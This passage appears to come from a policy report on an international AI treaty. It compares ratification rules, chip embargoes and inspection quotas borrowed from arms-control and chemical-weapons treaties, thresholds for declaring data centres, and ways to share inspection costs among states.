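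The test ban's problem is more the length of its list than the practice of naming states. Suppose each listed state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest. The chance that all 44 would ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. With two states, it is 90%. Real decisions aren't independent, since rivals tend to wait for each other, but an AI treaty that named only the United States and China would run far less risk of never taking effect than one that named every host and chip supplier. It would give both powers a veto, which they would have in practice anyway.

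The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better. It needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals in 1986, and it came into force in January 1989. The same rule would be a poor fit for AI because the United States alone has more than two thirds of the computing capacity, so it could bring the treaty into force with ten countries that have no clusters.

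Montreal's other provisions are more useful as models. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals, or in products containing them, with states outside the treaty. Barrett reports that members never had to impose this ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members would lose business to outsiders if they didn't carry it out. Rich countries also pay poorer ones' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks such payments help make the trade threat fair. A state that contributes little to a problem and has little interest in solving it isn't really free-riding, so punishing it for staying out is hard to justify.

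A ban on selling chips to non-members might do the same for an AI treaty, and in some ways it would be easier. Customs officers can identify an AI chip, whereas trade penalties work badly for climate partly because no one can tell from a steel bar how much carbon its maker emitted. The chip supply chain also has very few companies in it. Members would have the same motive to carry out the threat, since clusters would otherwise move to non-members.

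The Montreal Protocol had other advantages over a treaty on AI clusters. Substitutes for the chemicals it restricted were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old products were well placed to sell the new ones, whereas Nvidia and TSMC would just lose customers. Smuggling is also a problem for an AI treaty, since smugglers have already taken chips amounting to perhaps 660,000 H100 equivalents into China despite American controls.

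*Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) simulates an embargo on free-riders in a world with two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in how much environmental damage they suffer. The embargo sometimes stabilised a global agreement, but it could also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how unequal the groups were. Countries are extremely unequal in AI computing, so Montreal's success doesn't guarantee that a chip embargo would work.

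### Would a US–China coalition attract nearly everyone else?

Scher and colleagues say that a coalition including the United States and China could probably attract nearly all other states. The reasons they give for joining are security, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, where those aren't enough, avoiding economic sanctions. This is a judgement they don't model, and it assumes that governments have come to see superintelligence as a grave danger.

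MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends that assumption with seven historical alliances between rivals. For example, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But all seven alliances formed, so they can't show how often rivals fail to unite against a common threat. Those threats were also easier to see than the danger from AI. The essay acknowledges that critics could reasonably say this danger isn't clear, and predicts that it will become clearer.

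Even if governments came to fear superintelligence, security would be a weak reason for a small state to join. If the coalition prevented a catastrophe, non-members would be as safe as members. A non-member with no clusters would also have nothing for the coalition to strike. Joining wouldn't protect a state from attack anyway, because the draft allows strikes and sabotage as a last resort against members and non-members alike.

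Access to computing is a better incentive because the coalition can withhold it. Under the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips in significant numbers. Members can normally expect approval to buy chips, and outsiders can expect a refusal. Chipmaking machines are harder to get, since even a sale between members needs both the United States and China to agree. MIRI also proposes giving members time on the coalition's clusters for socially useful work and helping poorer members with costs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects similar ideas from other researchers, such as a joint research laboratory and a certification scheme whose members restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

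All this would be very attractive to a country that wants to host clusters. The draft gives a country that only wants to use AI less reason to join, because by default outsiders could still rent chips remotely in member states, under monitoring. Most countries without clusters already get their AI that way, so they could stay out and lose little. Scher and colleagues say that members could also cut off remote access. That would be a much stronger inducement, but the members' cloud companies would lose customers, and the countries hurt most would be those that had never planned to build anything dangerous.

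Sanctions have a mixed record. Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, notes that the United States hasn't had to sanction a partner government over its pursuit of nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. The threat may work so well that Washington seldom needs to carry it out, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, or few partners may have been tempted to seek nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan kept their weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

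The NPT is the best evidence for MIRI's claim. It has 191 parties, although it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Most states will evidently accept a very unequal treaty if they gain something from it and the great powers want it. But the NPT came into force in 1970, and China and France, two of the five privileged states, didn't join until 1992. AI chips improve every year or two, so states would have to join a treaty on them much faster.

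Malaysia's behaviour also supports the claim. Seer and Tseng report that the government distanced itself from a plan to use Huawei chips in its national AI system after new American guidance in May 2025. It did so under pressure from the United States alone, while China was offering an alternative. If both powers made the same demand, a host like Malaysia would have nowhere else to buy chips.

MIRI's claim therefore seems plausible for a treaty that both powers want badly enough to cut off chips and cloud services. It is less convincing for a treaty that only requires declarations. It's hard to imagine Washington and Beijing jointly sanctioning Brazil for failing to file a declaration, so such a treaty would have to rely on help and payments.

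### The case for middle powers acting first

Some researchers don't want to wait for the United States and China. They argue that middle powers, meaning states with real economic or military weight but no prospect of leading in AI, will otherwise have to attach themselves to one of the two and hope that it respects their independence. A group of middle powers could agree on rules among themselves and use their combined leverage to draw the great powers in. Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States in frontier AI, and advises them to build industries that complement AI, including semiconductors, robots and batteries.

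If every state except the United States and China joined a treaty that bound host states, it would cover about 18% of the world's AI capacity. American companies may own around half of that, so the hosts could declare American-owned chips making up perhaps 9% of world capacity without waiting for the United States to sign. But the companies could build their next sites in the United States, and the US government could withhold export licences from hosts that demanded too much.

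The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging precedent. States without nuclear weapons negotiated it largely among themselves. According to Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia*, no state with a nuclear arsenal has signed it, and few of the states that rely on an ally's arsenal for protection have. Japan and South Korea didn't formally take part in the talks.

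The members of the nuclear ban treaty had nothing that the nuclear powers needed, whereas a group that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could slow AI development everywhere by withholding chipmaking equipment, memory and processors. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, much as Japan does. The middle powers with the most leverage over AI are therefore among the least likely to use it against the United States, which could press them one at a time. A group without them would have much less leverage, and so would be more like the members of the nuclear ban treaty.

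### Rules written by two hosts

If the United States and China agreed first, other governments could object that they were being asked to follow rules they hadn't written, and under the MIRI draft they would be right. At first, amendments would need only the agreement of the United States and China in the Executive Council. Other parties could suggest changes, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's secretariat could immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days without asking the countries affected. A training run in the monitored middle band would also need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so if Norway joined, a Norwegian university could need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a medium-sized experiment.

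Scher and colleagues want decisions to require the agreement of only a few states, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. They would let the Council expand, possibly to include states with particular leverage over AI. Council members would also fund the regular budget, so a small state wouldn't have to pay for a system it didn't control.

Great-power rule can cause resentment. Barrett gives the example of Britain bringing climate change before the UN Security Council, which angered many countries without a seat because they wanted the subject to stay in the General Assembly, where each has a vote. The debate ended without a resolution or a statement. Barrett also warns that using coercive trade measures to support a treaty that other countries consider unfair could start a trade war.

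One reason to join is that many of these countries are already subject to rules made abroad, as Malaysia is to American export controls. A treaty would at least give Malaysia a procedure for disputes, though it would then have to satisfy two foreign governments.

The lack of a vote matters more to states that plan to build a lot. A member may leave the MIRI agreement on 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A country with neither would lose little by leaving, so it risks little by joining under rules that others can change. Portugal or the UAE, which both expect a large expansion, would be risking billions of dollars on the future decisions of two other governments. The Netherlands and South Korea would be putting some of their most valuable companies at risk, and could reasonably demand seats on the Council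 before signing.

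## Treaty rules that would spread the burden differently

A treaty's rules on inspections, reporting and payment can shift a good deal of the burden from one state to another. Negotiators could copy several formulas from older arms control treaties. The formula for chemical plants would open about a tenth of the known American AI sites and all of the known Chinese ones to inspection each year.

### The ceiling for chemical plants

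An inspection ceiling is the maximum number of inspections that a party must accept in a year. The OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* has one for the less dangerous parts of the chemical industry:

ceiling = 3 + 5% of declared sites, or 20 if that is lower

The convention also limits each site to two inspections a year in any one category.

The flat 3 inspections weigh most on states with few sites. The number of inspections then rises by one for every 20 sites, up to 340 sites. India, which declares 602 plants, is probably at the maximum.

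An advantage for AI is that declaring more sites would expose a state to few extra inspections. If China declared 40 sites on top of its three known ones, its inspection ceiling would rise only from 3 to 5. But a state could also dilute inspections by declaring each building as its own site. If the United States declared its 60 known campuses as 340 buildings, inspectors could make 20 visits instead of 6, but they would see 6% of the buildings rather than 10% of the campuses.

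The convention also sets a higher threshold for inspecting sites than for declaring them. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which have been used as weapons but also have large industrial uses, a state must declare sites with plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year, but inspectors visit only those that make more than 200 tonnes. If an AI treaty required declarations from 10,000 H100e and inspections from 100,000, then based on the September records, eight states would have to declare sites, but only the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Malaysia would have to admit inspectors.

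States report their Schedule 3 output in ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Ranges would make AI declarations less revealing too. But the highest chemical range is "above 100,000 tonnes", and a similarly open-ended range for AI would hide how fast the largest campuses were growing.

### Proportional and equal quotas

NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Its *Protocol on Inspection*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, set inspection quotas as percentages of a state's "objects of verification". These were mostly military units of about brigade or regiment size, storage sites and airfields. The quota was 20% in the first 120 days, 10% a year during three years of weapons cuts, 20% in the next 120 days, and 15% a year after that.

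Every state had to accept at least one inspection of its objects a year, however few it had. No state had to accept more than half its quota from the same country. That limit works when a treaty has many parties, but if only the United States and China joined an AI treaty, half of each country's quota would go unused.

New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, ten at bases for deployed missiles and bombers and eight of non-deployed systems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argued that this compared well with the 28 inspections allowed under the earlier START I treaty. Those 28 were for 70 sites in four former Soviet republics, or 0.4 inspections per site. New START covered 35 sites in Russia, and each base inspection could check what had previously taken two. If each base inspection is counted as two, the 18 inspections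 were equivalent to 28, or 0.8 per site. The scope of each inspection can therefore matter as much as the number of inspections.

The table applies the three rules to four invented states. A and C have the same number of sites above 10,000 H100e as the United States and China, respectively, in the September records. Fractions are rounded down, and the percentages assume that inspectors visit a different site each time. New START had only two parties, so the last column gives each state's obligations under a similar two-party treaty.

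| State | Declared sites | Chemical ceiling | CFE quota (15%) | New START quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 (10% of sites) | 9 (15%) | 18 (30%) |
| B | 10 | 3 (30%) | 1 (10%) | 18 (each site nearly twice) |
| C | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) | 18 (each site six times) |
| D | 1 | 2 (the site twice) | 1 (100%) | 18 (the site 18 times) |

The chemical ceiling favours A, which has to open a much smaller share of its sites than any other state. Without the brief limit of two visits per site, D would have to accept three.

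The CFE quota puts less of the burden on the smaller hosts. A would receive nine of the twelve inspections, which is close to its share of the sites. B benefits most because its quota of 1.5 rounds down to 1. The minimum of one still burdens D, whose only site would be inspected every year.

Equal quotas favour A even more than the chemical ceiling does, at least if its rival is C. A's inspectors could visit each of C's three sites every two months, while C's inspectors would see fewer than a third of A's. Equal quotas suited the United States and Russia because their arsenals were similar in size. If the parties added the chemical limit of two visits per site, C would have to accept only six inspections and A would still have to accept 18, so the quotas would no longer be equal.

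Which rule Beijing should prefer depends on how many large sites China has, and only Beijing knows that number. Most of China's capacity is at sites that no public list includes. Going by the public lists, Washington might prefer the chemical or equal rule and Beijing the proportional one. But if China has 60 large sites too, it would be in A's position under every rule.

The CFE treaty also had a rule for forces stationed abroad, which could apply to clusters with foreign owners. An inspection of an American unit in Germany counted against the American quota, and officials from both countries escorted the inspectors. Under the same rule, an inspection of CoreWeave's cluster in Norway would count against the American quota. Norway would still have to let the inspectors in, but its own quota would be free for sites that Norwegian companies own.

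### A negotiated number for each state

Governments can also bargain over each state's share of the burden instead of using a formula. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. FAS's *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, an annex to the treaty, lists how many flights each member had to accept in a year: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany, 7 for Norway and 2 for Portugal. Graef (2020) explains that the quotas roughly followed country size and that no state could make more flights than it had to accept. Canada, the second-largest country in the world, had the same quota as Germany, so bargaining evidently mattered too.

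Equal quotas didn't lead to equal scrutiny. The annex also allocated the first flights, 28 over Russia and Belarus and four over the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* also gives a figure of four for flights over the United States. The United States and ten of its partners, counting Benelux as one, had asked to observe Russia and Belarus, while only Russia and Belarus had flights over the United States. If the parties to an AI treaty chose whom to inspect, American allies would probably send most of their inspectors to China, and China could face far more visits than the United States under identical quotas.

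With negotiated quotas, a government knows exactly what it is accepting, but the quotas become outdated. One that looked right for Portugal today would look far too low after the expansion at Sines, and changing it would require another negotiation. Careful bargaining also didn't keep the largest parties in the *Treaty on Open Skies*. The United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, according to the Government of Canada's record of the treaty.

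### Reduced duties for states with little to declare

The longest experience with exempting small states comes from nuclear inspections. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the Small Quantities Protocol, an addition to a state's inspection agreement that suspended most of the detailed rules on reporting and inspection. States could adopt it if they had little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility.

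By 2005 the protocol was in force in 76 states, according to the IAEA. That year the agency's Board of Governors concluded that the protocol was a weakness in the inspection system. VCDNP (2022) explains that it was too easy to qualify for and suspended too many duties. A state could hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them, so inspectors could hardly tell whether it still qualified.

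The problem was more pressing because Saudi Arabia, one of about 30 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a standard inspection agreement, was seeking a protocol at the time. Still, a light duty can be better than none. PBS (2005) reported that most analysts and diplomats thought the IAEA would learn something about the Saudi programme even from a deal with the protocol.

The Board therefore kept the protocol and tightened it. Under the IAEA's *Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), a state with an existing or planned nuclear facility can't have the protocol. States with the protocol must file an initial report on their nuclear material, and the IAEA may inspect them. They must also notify the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility.

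The 1974 text has been replaced slowly because each state has to agree to the change. For 2024, the IAEA could reach a conclusion about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all still had the 1974 text.

An AI treaty could offer a similar exemption to states with, say, fewer than 10,000 H100e in total. Drafters should put the exemption in the main text, so that they can tighten it for all states at once. They should also copy the rule that the exemption ends when a state decides to build. The UAE, for example, would have taken on full duties when it approved the Stargate campus.

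### Counting a state's total capacity

The revised nuclear protocol looks at how much material a state has in total as well as at its facilities. The same could work for computing. A state would have duties if it met either of two tests, for example:

largest site ≥ 100,000 H100e, or national total ≥ 1,000,000 H100e

A test based on each state's total computing capacity would make China's inclusion much more secure. China has only one known site above 100,000 H100e, but it passes that test even without its smuggled chips. Splitting a campus into small sites also wouldn't help a state avoid the treaty.

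Few other states would meet the second test. All countries other than the United States and China had about 4 million H100e combined at the end of 2025. Malaysia is the most likely to reach a million, since one site in Johor alone was due to have 584,000 by now. If the parties used only the national total, the United Kingdom would have no duties for its one known site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* is a precedent for declaring totals. It requires states to report how much of each Schedule 3 chemical the country produced, imported and exported, with a breakdown by trading partner. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, the other parties could compare a state's declared total with the sum of its declared sites. If China declared a total of 1.9 million H100e but listed only its three known sites, which have 236,000, the other parties could ask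 where the remaining 1.7 million or so were.

A declared national total is hard to verify because it can't be photographed the way a site can. Uncertainty about chip smuggling alone would let China understate its capacity by hundreds of thousands of H100e without obviously contradicting other evidence. A total can't replace a list of sites, and is most useful as a check on it.

### Nil declarations from everyone else

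A treaty could require every party to file a declaration each year, even if it has nothing to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each new party to declare whether it has chemical weapons. A nil declaration takes a government little effort, but it puts on record a claim that the country has no facilities to declare. If a large cluster were then found on its territory, the government couldn't say that it simply hadn't reported yet.

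Requiring a nil declaration from those with nothing to report would at least distinguish them from those who ignored the duty to report. The European reporting scheme for data centres has no such rule, so a missing report didn't show which was true of an operator.

Some nil declarations would be wrong because the government didn't know what it was hosting, and others would be deliberately false. The old nuclear protocol suggests that a claim to have nothing is worth little if nobody may check it. The CFE treaty handled this well by requiring each state with territory in the treaty area to accept at least one challenge inspection a year, in an area of up to 65 square kilometres that the inspecting state chose. A similar rule for AI would place a small but real burden on states with no clusters, and some would surely ask why they should admit inspectors to look for something they don't have.

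### Recalculating the threshold

Since a fixed threshold goes out of date, the parties could agree to recalculate it every year or two. The effect on each state depends on what they tie the threshold to.

The treaty's parties might raise the threshold in line with the growth of computing, to keep the number of declared sites manageable. On current projections, a threshold of 100,000 H100 equivalents would rise to about 460,000 by the end of 2028. At that level, the treaty would cover Portugal's site but none of China's known ones, which the United States would be unlikely to accept.

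A treaty might instead lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability halved every year, a threshold of 100,000 H100e would fall to 25,000 after two years. On the projections for 2028, at least eight states would then have sites to declare. This would match the threshold more closely to the danger, but it would put new duties on states with smaller clusters.

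In either case a published schedule gives governments notice, as the CFE treaty did by setting different percentages for each phase in advance. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China could change the thresholds whenever they agreed to. A schedule can't account for a sudden breakthrough in training methods, so negotiators would probably want an emergency procedure as well, and small states would want a time limit on that procedure.

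### Who pays for inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the OPCW's general costs by the United Nations scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. But a state that had a chemical weapons factory normally pays for the inspections there. An AI treaty could likewise share costs by ability to pay or by how much there is to inspect in each state.

The UN scale for 2025 to 2027 assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China. The next table compares these shares with shares of hosted AI capacity, using the IAEA's €139 million for nuclear verification as an example budget.

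| Rule | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted capacity | 72% (€100 million) | 10% (€14 million) | 18% (€25 million) |
| UN scale | 22% (€31 million) | 20% (€28 million) | 58% (€81 million) |

Dividing the costs by the UN scale instead of by hosted capacity would cut the American share by more than two thirds and double China's. Countries with no clusters would also have to pay for inspections of other countries' data centres, which they would probably resent. If only the United States and China joined, the United States would pay 52% of the costs under the UN scale and 88% under a split by hosted capacity.

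Charging states by declared capacity seems fairer, but it gives them a reason to declare less than they have. That incentive is weak because inspections cost so little compared with data centres. For the big hosts, how to divide the cost is mostly a question of principle. Poorer members might need help with their own reporting costs, as the Montreal Protocol's fund provides.

Under the CFE treaty, the inspecting state paid for its team's travel to and from the inspected country. This rule discourages frivolous requests, but in an AI treaty it would leave most inspections to the governments that could afford them.

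### Equal rules and weaker checks

A serious objection to the chemical ceiling and to equal quotas is that they can weaken the checks where most of the computing is, even though they treat states alike on paper. In the example above, A has 81% of the sites but would receive only 43% of the inspections under the chemical ceiling. If inspectors picked six of its 60 sites at random each year, they would need about 28 years for a 95% chance of having visited any particular site, compared with one year in C. A treaty meant to restrain the leading AI powers can't work if inspectors rarely visit the leader's sites.

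Inspectors could choose sites by size instead of at random. Six visits a year would be enough to reach the five largest American sites, which have 28% of the IT power in Epoch AI's census. This would focus inspections where a violation would matter most, without changing the ceiling on visits. Some visits would still have to be random, because an operator who knew that inspectors always went to the biggest campuses could break the rules at a smaller one.

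Matching inspection effort to risk is harder between states, because someone has to judge which states are risky. When the IAEA tried to plan its inspections around each state as a whole, its members asked for so much explanation that the director general followed his 2013 report with the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). An AI inspectorate that singled out China for its unlisted sites, or the United States for its size, would face the same questions from a government with far more power over it. A written formula based on capacity would be easier to defend, but it would again send most inspectors to the United States.

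A quota for inspecting declared sites does not help with undeclared ones, which need challenge inspections. Under the CFE treaty, each challenge inspection counted against the quota of ordinary inspections, so looking for hidden forces meant checking fewer declared ones. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for challenge inspections, which seems better for AI. Outsiders have probably already found most American capacity, so routine inspections would cover most of it, while challenge inspections would matter more in China.
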